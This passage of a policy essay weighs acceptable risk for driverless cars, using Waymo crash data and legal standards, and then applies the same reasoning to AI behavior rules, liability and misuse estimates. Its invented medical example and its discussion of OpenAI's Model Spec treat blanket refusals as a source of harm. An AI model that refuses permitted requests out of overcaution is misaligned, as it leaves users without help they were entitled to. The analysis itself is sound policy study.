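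Koopman and Wagner propose allowing cars on the road when their expected safety is acceptable, even though the true risk might be higher, as long as developers use data from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm from a wrong estimate. If those 100 cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about one extra death every four years. The uncertainty never goes away entirely, because each software update changes how the cars drive and makes data from earlier miles less informative.

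### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of streets, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

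| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 841 |
| Pedestrian injured | 0.34 | 0.03 | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 0.24 | 0.03 | 86% | 56 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 0.16 | 0.03 | 82% | 36 |

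These rates count the vehicles involved in crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has crashed at the same rate as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

The figures imply that driverless cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small could be partly luck, but the expected count is unlikely to be above nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85 percent.

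Waymo chose the comparison, and some of its choices make its cars look safer. It assumes that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes by human drivers, and raises the human rate to match. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The human drivers also include people who are drunk or driving old cars with few safety features. Waymo cites a study, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with the company, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than even recent models driven by humans.

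An independent study by IIHS, the insurers' research institute, supports the general conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and includes only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than for humans, though the sample there was small.

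Nobody can make the same comparison for other companies. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but American rules don't require companies to publish how far their cars drive, and only Waymo does so voluntarily. A good record for Waymo is weak evidence about the safety of a competitor with different software and sensors.

### Deaths are still too few to count

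Waymo includes deaths in its most serious category but doesn't report a separate death rate because, it says, its cars haven't driven enough miles. At the national average, 271 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths.

Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Counting only that death, Waymo's rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human average of 1.09, but it could also be far lower. The human average is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

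Fault can matter a lot when there are so few cases. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of deaths regardless of fault would include him, as it should if the human figures include similar cases. But it would be hard to learn much about Waymo's driving from one such death.

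Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is weak evidence because the developer ran the simulation itself. The large drop in serious injuries is better evidence, because most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the death count is not yet enough to confirm this.

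### One fault in thousands of cars

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo issued a software recall over school buses that December.

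Cars with such faults can still have a low crash rate, since a car can pass many school buses before it hits a child. But this means past crashes may not reliably predict future ones. A human driver who misunderstands a road closure endangers people near one car, while the same mistake in software affects a whole fleet. However, a software update can correct every car within days, which is impossible with human drivers.

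### What the law asks for

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall. The government's draft principles cover matters such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users, according to the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology association. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also considers congestion and accessibility as criteria for consenting to passenger services.

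A careful driver is a much harder standard to meet than an average one. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the United States. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles, and none of those crashes would have happened without alcohol, the death rate for everyone else is about 0.64 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for all drivers. A car 10 percent safer than average would have a rate of 0.98, about 50 percent higher than that of sober drivers. This exaggerates the gap, because some of the crashes would have happened anyway. Still, a car allowed under RAND's loosest rule could fail Britain's standard.

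Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that licensing the cars is justified only if they promise less harm than human driving, or "a positive balance of risks". It accepted that some unavoidable risk would remain. Besides this test of total harm, it said that in an unavoidable accident the people who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. Germany's 2021 law lets driverless vehicles operate in approved areas under remote human supervision, but doesn't specify how many crashes are acceptable.

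In the United States, federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. States decide who may drive on their roads. California requires permits for testing and for carrying the public, while some other states require much less.

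The recall system is poor at catching a car that simply drives badly. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old. It would crash more than most human drivers, but an investigator might find no specific fault to fix. Human 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers and soon improve, but a company could run the same immature software in every car in a city.

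### Fewer deaths, different victims

Koopman mainly argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a lower death toll is only the first requirement. He imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, killed by cars that were speeding and had run red lights. He expects the public to reject the cars despite the 30,000 lives saved a year.

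In a less extreme example, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but pedestrians face three times today's risk. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so about 22,600 people would die each year, far fewer than 40,000, but all of them would be people who can't afford the taxis.

Koopman therefore proposes several requirements and says a driverless car must meet all of them. It should be no more dangerous overall than comparable human-driven cars, and it should not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group of road users. It should not drive in ways that could lead a person to lose their license. It should also avoid crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid, even if someone else would be to blame. For example, if another driver runs a red light and the robotaxi has time to stop, it should stop. Like a risk cap, these requirements rule out some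 options before anyone compares totals.

Much of this is a prediction about public opinion, and public anger doesn't show that a policy is wrong. But the examples also raise a question of fairness, because pedestrians would face more danger without getting the benefit of a safer ride. The requirement not to drive negligently is also justified because developers can usually identify and correct behavior such as running red lights, which would prevent the resulting deaths without giving up the cars.

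The case for applying every requirement strictly is weaker. If a fleet prevented 20,000 deaths a year but caused ten more among construction workers, banning it until the company had solved the problem would cause far more deaths than it prevented. It would be better to keep the cars away from construction sites in the meantime. Koopman allows some flexibility by objecting only to a "substantive" increase in a group's risk.

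So far, Waymo's figures show no shift of risk to people outside the car, since injuries have fallen more among pedestrians than in any other group of road users it reports. The figures don't separate children from adults. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Koopman would also ask whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a school.

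He also objects to counting crashes per mile because cheap robotaxis may lead people to travel more or to give up buses and trains, which are safer. Waymo replies that total driving would have to increase by more than 80 percent for crashes to rise, but this understates its case. At its present rate of injury crashes, its cars could drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before causing more injuries overall. The objection would be stronger against a car only 10 percent safer than a human driver, because a small increase in travel would cancel the benefit.

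### The cost of waiting and what people want

Delaying driverless cars also kills people, as delaying medicines does. If Waymo's comparison is right, its cars prevent about 310 injury crashes, including 20 with a serious injury or death, for every 100 million miles they drive in place of people. A city that keeps the cars out while it waits for better proof is accepting those crashes. This argument was weaker in 2017, when it rested on forecasts. It still doesn't justify letting in a company that hasn't shown similar results, or tolerating a fault that the developer could fix without taking the cars off the road.

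Many people want the cars to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu and colleagues found in a 2019 study that Chinese respondents would tolerate them if they were four to five times as safe, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths. RAND's stricter rule required a similar improvement and led to additional deaths in the model. In the United States, about six in ten drivers told the motoring organization AAA in 2025 that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

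A careful driver can reasonably want a driverless car to be more than slightly safer than the average driver, because a car that is 10 percent safer than average may be more dangerous than driving herself. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found in 2021 that people also demand more because most of them think they drive better than average, and many must be wrong. But a regulator decides which cars to allow on the road, not which car each person should ride in. A careful driver who would never use a robotaxi is still safer when one takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk.

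## What would it mean to set AI behavior rules this way?

A developer would estimate how many people would be harmed under each possible rule for its AI model, compare the totals, and perhaps also limit the risk to any one person. Developers know roughly how many people a rule affects but seldom how much it changes anyone's risk, so they can't yet calculate the number harmed the way road agencies calculate deaths.

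### One line for everyone who asks

A behavior specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should respond and act. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Users and outside developers can't override the top two levels, root and system. The third level covers instructions from developers who build products on the model, and the fourth covers instructions from users. Guidelines are the lowest level, and the model may set one aside when the context calls for it. For example, it may swear, despite a guideline against it, if a user asks for a realistic pirate.

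The rule against encouraging self-harm is at the root level. The rule on medical, legal and financial questions is at the developer level, so a company building a tool for doctors could change it. By default, the model should give information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one of the Spec's examples, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. A good reply explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure typically causes this, lists common reasons such as dehydration, and advises the user when to see a doctor, instead of just stating the diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension."

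A doctor can examine a patient who reports this symptom, but a line in the Spec applies to everyone who describes it to the model, including a few who will have a serious heart problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the model rarely has complete information about a user's situation or intentions. Whoever writes the line is therefore choosing a policy for a mixed population, much as a screening committee does when it sets a cutoff.

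Another example in the Spec is a user who has lost their job, can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy an ordinary item that could also be used for suicide. OpenAI wants the model to respond with concern and suggest a crisis line instead of naming a shop. Some people who send that message will want the item only for its ordinary use, and they lose a little time so that the model doesn't help someone who intends to die.

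Models don't always follow the Spec, just as drivers don't always keep to the posted limit. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and training sometimes teaches them behavior that conflicts with it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how well the models comply, though a model could comply perfectly with a rule that does more harm than good.

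### A million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users then, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number at 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported over 900 million weekly users but gave no new rate. At the old rate, that would be about 1.35 million people. The 2025 post also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap somewhat.

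These rates are rough. OpenAI compares finding such conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15 percent. The system could also miss people who never mention their plans.

More importantly, the figures count people who had certain conversations, not deaths that ChatGPT caused or prevented. Many of these people would have had the same thoughts without it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. It is impossible to tell from one case whether a different rule would have saved her, and no one can identify the people who are alive because a reply persuaded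 them to call a crisis line.

To calculate a toll, OpenAI would also need to know how much a rule changes each person's risk. If a new wording of the self-harm rule changed the yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 for 1.35 million people, it would cause or prevent 135 deaths a year, but no one could tell which from the published figures.

OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated version of its GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91 percent of them, up from 77 percent before the update. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9 percent by 1.2 million therefore wouldn't give the number of people who get a bad reply each week. Failure is also partly a matter of judgment, since clinicians rating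 such replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65 percent less common in real conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The current rate would be 3.5 percent if 10 percent of replies fell short before, or 0.35 percent if 1 percent did.

### An invented example: answer or refuse?

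All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten million people a year ask a chatbot the same medical question. If the model answers, one in 100,000 comes to serious harm, for instance by misapplying the advice. If it refuses, one in 20,000 does, for instance by putting off treatment.

| Rule | Harm from answers | Harm from refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
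| Refuse everyone | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Answer adults, refuse minors | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| The same, with mistakes about age | 27 | 29 | 56 |

If the developer has to treat everyone alike, answering is the better choice by total harm, because 400 fewer people come to harm. The developer may still prefer to refuse, for the same reason that drug officials fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. A lawyer can read the transcript of a harmful answer in court, but someone who puts off treatment after a refusal may never connect the delay to the refusal.

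Now suppose that 80 of the 100 people harmed by answers are minors, and that only 100,000 minors ask the question. An answer then carries a risk of one in 1,250 for a minor and about one in 500,000 for an adult. A risk cap of one in 10,000 would forbid answering minors. If the model can't tell who is a minor, it must refuse everyone, and the toll rises from 100 to 500. As with the two plant sites, the cap protects a small group but increases total harm.

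A developer that can identify minors doesn't face this choice, because it can answer adults and refuse minors. This brings the toll down to 25. A total count also favors this rule, because refusing minors harms five of them and answering them harms 80.

But real age checks make errors. The last row assumes the system mistakes 10 percent of minors for adults and 5 percent of adults for minors. The toll is then about 56, and nearly half of it comes from refusing adults. A minor's average risk is about one in 8,000, still above the cap. To meet the cap, the system could mistake no more than about one minor in 15 for an adult.

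The developer could also look for a better reply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a change in September 2025 from ordinary refusals to "safe completion", meant to be more helpful when a request is close to a safety boundary. In the example, the model might give a general explanation and list the symptoms that require a doctor. If that reply harmed one person in 200,000, giving it to everyone would harm 50 people, half as many as a full answer.

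### Expected harm from misuse

Developers also have to decide who may use a model that could help criminals. Several have published thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these are hard to compare because each company uses its own wording and tests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose putting them on a common scale:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

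They apply this to each kind of attack and add up the extra harm AI would cause. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. A powerful model adds 20 percent more, 12 percent of those succeed, and each success costs $10,000. The extra harm is $19.2 billion a year.

They added up ten kinds of cyberattack for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI developer Anthropic. The result depends on how the company releases the model:

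| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers, online | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

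Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risks. The totals for all three kinds of release to the general public exceed it, even at the low end of the range. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the law refers to damage from a single incident and their totals cover a year of mostly small attacks.

On these numbers, safety filters remove about 40 percent of the harm from public online access, while vetting customers removes more than 99 percent. But this contrast comes directly from the assumptions. For instance, Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting lets through only a thousandth of the harm from the least skilled attackers. They warn that their inputs are illustrative and that nobody should base release decisions on them without independent validation. The ranges in the table reflect only uncertainty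 about the total cost of cybercrime, so the real uncertainty is much wider.

One especially doubtful input is the 60 percent chance of success assumed for break-ins to large company networks. It is based on Mythos Preview completing a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The paper also multiplies estimates for each step of an attack, which gives 8.4 percent, but doesn't resolve the conflict.

The main estimate also leaves out the model's help to defenders, who can use it to find and fix weaknesses. In a separate calculation, Anterola and colleagues assume better defenses cancel three-quarters of the harm from simpler attacks such as phishing, which lowers the total for public online access from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

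They give no total for biological misuse. An attacker has to succeed at every step of a biological attack. If the chance of success is 50 percent at one step and 1 percent at another, the chance of completing both is 0.5 percent. A model that made the first step certain would raise this only to 1 percent. AI has helped most with finding information. The practical steps remain difficult, though Anterola and colleagues think new tools are making them easier.

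Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to show how often they are attempted, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these figures but can't check them against real events. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a number. That seems right, because a precise figure would obscure the guesswork behind it. A developer that releases a model still accepts some biological risk, even if it can't say how much.

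### Evidence that roads and medicines have

AI developers could test rules the way drug companies test drugs, by randomly assigning users to different versions. OpenAI already uses experiments to decide how long its models should think before replying. Effects on deaths are much harder to study. Suppose one user in 1,000 in a high-risk group would die by suicide within a year, and a better rule would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A trial would need about 1.5 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

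That isn't impossibly large, since England's trial of extra mammograms was larger. But OpenAI would have to link very private conversations to death records to find out which users had died. Its October 2025 post reports on the quality of replies, not on what happened to the people who read them.

A trial would also help establish a baseline. A road has a crash record from before the limit changed, but the effect of a refusal depends on what the person does next. They might see a doctor, search the web, ask a less careful chatbot or give up. Without knowing how many people do each, a developer can't tell whether a refusal prevents harm or only moves it elsewhere.

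Police count road deaths independently of carmakers, but a chatbot's developer holds the conversations and decides what counts as a sign of danger. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Lawsuits reveal some deaths, and a California court has combined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. But these cases include only people whose families suspected the chatbot and sued.

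Outsiders can also test the product. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of one such failure. Like crash tests, these tests can expose a dangerous fault without showing how many people it has hurt. Anterola and colleagues hope incident reports required by new laws in California and the European Union will improve their estimates.

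Users also adapt to the rules, as drivers do to a new speed limit. Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, lie about their age or switch to another chatbot, and criminals have strong reasons to do so.

The models also change quickly, so a one-year trial could easily outlast the model it was meant to evaluate. OpenAI tested GPT-5 in October 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

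### Advantages that road authorities lack

A developer can correct a mistake quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The FDA took 12 years to withdraw Makena, the injection that failed to prevent premature births. OpenAI also revised the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. But quick revision helps only if the developer notices the harm. If an update led people to put off seeing a doctor, a system that looks for dangerous content might never detect the harm.

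Developers can also try a rule before anyone is exposed to it. OpenAI runs new models through difficult test conversations before release, whereas a road authority can't replay last year's traffic at a lower speed. Bad replies are also far more common than deaths, so a developer can tell within days whether bad replies have become rarer. But the quality of a reply is a surrogate endpoint, like tumor size in a cancer trial, and a reply that clinicians rate highly may not keep anyone alive.

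Rules for AI models can also differ by user. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When a teenager seems to be at serious risk, the model should offer safer alternatives and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company offered approved defenders two levels of access to its cybersecurity models. Road authorities can set lower limits near schools but have few ways to give each driver a different limit.

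Such rules can protect a vulnerable group without refusing everyone else, as in the medical example. To apply them, the developer needs to know more about its users, which reduces their privacy. Some users also have a reason to mislead the developer, such as a teenager who wants the answers that adults get.

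## May a private company make these choices?

Companies already make these choices. A carmaker decides how strong a bumper should be, and OpenAI decides how ChatGPT replies to someone who mentions suicide. But a company profits from the risk and seldom has to explain its reasoning to the people who bear that risk. American juries have punished companies heavily after seeing such reasoning in writing, which gives an AI developer a reason not to find out how many people its rules harm.

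### The Ford Pinto

In 1973 analysts at Ford estimated the costs and benefits of making vehicles less likely to leak fuel and burn when they roll over. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces their figures:

| Item | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
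| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of changing cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

In a memo to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, Ford used a figure of $200,000 per death to argue against a proposed rule. The memo covered every manufacturer's vehicles, not just Ford's small car, the Pinto, and dealt with rollovers, not rear-end crashes. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own estimate of what a death cost society, mostly in lost earnings, not what Ford expected to pay in court. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed this out in 1991, correcting the popular story that Ford knew the Pinto caught fire when hit from behind and decided that paying for the deaths was cheaper than an $11 repair.

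That low price determined the result. The change would have passed the test if preventing a death had been valued at about $690,000, or roughly $5 million in today's money. The transport department now uses a value of $14.2 million.

The lawsuit concerned a different danger, fire after a rear-end collision. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when a car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 mph, according to the California Court of Appeals' *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe disfigurement. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Gray's family received about $560,000. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals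 court upheld that amount.

In Ford's crash tests, the Pinto's fuel tank leaked after impacts at 21 mph. The appeals court also relied on a 1971 Ford report, separate from the rollover memo, that recommended waiting until 1976 to add protection costing $4 to $8 a car, in order to save $20.9 million. The court had to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the side that won at trial, so its opinion is not a neutral history. Ford argued at trial that the car that hit the Pinto was going faster than 50 mph.

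Schwartz did not clear Ford. He thought the company had probably turned down about $9 worth of reinforcement to save money, knowing that more people would die as a result. But the Pinto was not unusually deadly overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports his finding that the car had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, against 7.3 for small cars generally. Its rate of deaths in rear-end fires, which the reinforcement could have reduced, was about 22 percent higher than that of other small cars.

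### Why a company might not want to know

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2000) tested how jurors react when a company has weighed lives against costs. He gave 489 jury-eligible people a written case about a car accident. In some versions the company had analyzed the risk beforehand, and the analyses differed in method and in the value assigned to a life.

People were more likely to award punitive damages if the company had done an analysis. Following the government's method didn't protect the company, and using a higher value of life led to larger awards. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, explains that jurors wanted to send a message by going above the company's own figure. If the company valued a life at $1 million, an award of $2 million might be enough to send that message, but if it used $7 million, a juror might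 choose $10 million.

Another 197 people judged further scenarios. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) reports that the awards varied with how the trial presented the analysis. In a second experiment, mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

Before an accident, a company compares the cost of an $11 part with a tiny chance of a fire, but jurors later compare it with a particular person's burns. The company's analysis also proves that it knew about the danger, which is a standard reason for awarding punitive damages.

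Real trials have followed this pattern. In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.9 billion to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, after seeing an engineer's memo that also valued each death at $200,000. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror said. Geistfeld (2001) quotes a commentator who took the verdict to mean that such an analysis "should never be written down".

The experiments probably exaggerate the danger to companies. Survey respondents don't sit through a trial, and judges often reduce large awards. The judge in the GM case cut the punitive damages from $4.8 billion to about $1 billion. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury research that included Viscusi's, because Exxon had partly paid for the research. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds the main result unsurprising after the uproar over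 the Pinto.

Jurors may also object to how companies weigh lives rather than to weighing them at all. American courts often call a company negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test known as the Hand formula. In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, the legal scholar Emad Atiq proposes that before comparing totals, courts compare the largest cost any one person would bear with the largest expected loss any one person would face. Atiq thinks this explains the Pinto verdict, since avoiding a risk of burning to death would have cost each buyer no more than a few dollars.

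The case for the change is weaker than that sounds, because the expected loss depends on the chance of a fire. On the memo's figures, the average benefit per vehicle was about $4, so the average owner would lose by paying $11. Atiq's test supports the change only if some people faced nearly three times the average risk, or if a death should be valued at much more than $200,000. At least the second condition seems to hold.

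Victims can use cost-benefit analysis too. Maria Calles sued Scripto over a cigarette lighter that wasn't childproof, arguing that a $50 million change would have prevented $200 million to $270 million in damage. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that a jury could find the company negligent on those facts, and the parties settled.

Still, a company that expects to be punished for analysing risks has a reason not to analyse them. In 2007 GM estimated that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost about $100 million. Viscusi found no evidence that anyone there estimated how many lives a recall would save. At the transport department's 2015 value of $9.2 million per death prevented, a recall would have been worth the cost if it prevented 11 deaths. GM later attributed 124 deaths to the switch. The company had told employees to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety"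 in documents. Viscusi blames this culture on earlier verdicts, though a company that wanted to hide its faults might have done the same without them.

An AI developer has a similar incentive. In the invented medical example, a study showing that answers harm 100 people and refusals harm 500 would support answering. In court, a lawyer for one of the 100 could use the same study to show that the developer knew people would be hurt. A developer that never did the study might pay less in damages, but it wouldn't know that refusing harms more people.

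### Regulators and developers compared

Congress told the EPA to limit soot, and voters can replace the politicians responsible. OpenAI has no public mandate to decide what ChatGPT tells a suicidal person. But companies don't normally need one to design their products, and governments can use their mandates for other purposes, as Britain did when it raised NICE's cost-effectiveness limit in a trade deal. The lack of a mandate matters more when a company's rules affect as many people as a law does, as OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT do.

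American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the important ones. Ford's rollover memo was part of such a process, in which the regulator had published the dollar value it placed on a death and anyone could dispute it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and some of its reasons, but it is free to ignore objections. Governments sometimes do little better. New Zealand raised its speed limits again without analyzing the costs and benefits, and EPA put its decision to stop assigning a dollar value to deaths from soot in a rule about gas turbines. Even so, officials in both cases had to publish enough for critics to see what was missing.

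People affected by an American agency's rule can often ask a court to review it before anyone is hurt. A court struck down the rule on window blind cords partly because of arithmetic mistakes, but a court couldn't send a line of the Model Spec back to OpenAI for such mistakes. Court review of government has limits, though, since nobody can sue to enforce the White House's orders on cost-benefit analysis.

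Companies are easier to hold liable than agencies. Federal law generally prevents people from suing an agency for damages over a policy choice, so a family can't recover money from EPA for setting a soot limit too high, whereas a chatbot user's family can sue the developer. The risk of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to be careful that officials lack, though only about harm that someone can trace to the product.

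A developer also earns money from the risk, because stricter safeguards can drive customers away, whereas an EPA official's salary doesn't rise when a limit is loose. But officials have other interests, such as winning elections or pleasing an industry that may later employ them, and a company can lose heavily from a scandal. Viscusi argues that a company that values lives as the government does would make the same choices as fully informed customers. But Pinto buyers didn't know about the danger of the fuel tank, and a company that profits from a risk has a reason not to disclose it.

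Governments rely on hypothetical consent for risks such as soot, which nobody can opt out of breathing. ChatGPT users can switch to another chatbot, which is closer to real consent. But that option offers little protection to someone in a crisis, or to a patient who can't tell that an answer is wrong.

People who don't use the product have no such choice. The victim of a phishing message written with an AI model may never have used one, and people outside the United States can't vote for the officials who oversee American developers. National regulators also affect outsiders. The American decision on RotaShield helped deprive poorer countries of a useful vaccine. Foreign governments have some power over developers. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks. But blocking a chatbot in one country doesn't stop criminals elsewhere from using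 it to attack people there.

These differences support outside limits on what a company may do to people who gain nothing from its product or can't judge the danger. They don't show that companies should leave every such decision to the state, which could hardly approve each line of a behavior specification.

### How much risk may a business impose?

Tobey Scharding argues in *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) that contractualist theories, including the ex ante view, overlook how much people differ in their willingness to take risks. Some people could reasonably reject a limit that others would accept. Scharding proposes calculating a population's average risk preference and allowing only risks below it.

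Suppose half the population would accept a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 for a product's benefits, and the other half would accept only one in a million. The average is about one in 20,000. A limit set at that average doesn't depend on the company's profits and would apply equally to a government. But the cautious half could face 50 times the risk they are willing to take, so they seem to have the same complaint that Scharding raises against other theories.

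An average makes most sense for risks that people must share, such as an attack on a power grid. For risks to users themselves, a developer can offer stricter settings, so cautious people do not have to accept the average.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles for training a model. About half of the ideas overlapped with the 58 principles the company had written for its model Claude.

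Anthropic's list, unlike the public's, had a rule against offering medical advice, though the model could discuss general questions about biology and medicine. The public's list favored answers that were helpful, were well grounded in facts, and encouraged people to consult other sources.

But the participants mostly voted on broad values, without estimates of how many people each rule would harm. One of their principles favors the response least likely to injure someone "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". This principle doesn't settle what to do when answering harms some people and refusing harms others. A developer could instead show a panel the expected harms of each rule and ask which rule it would choose.

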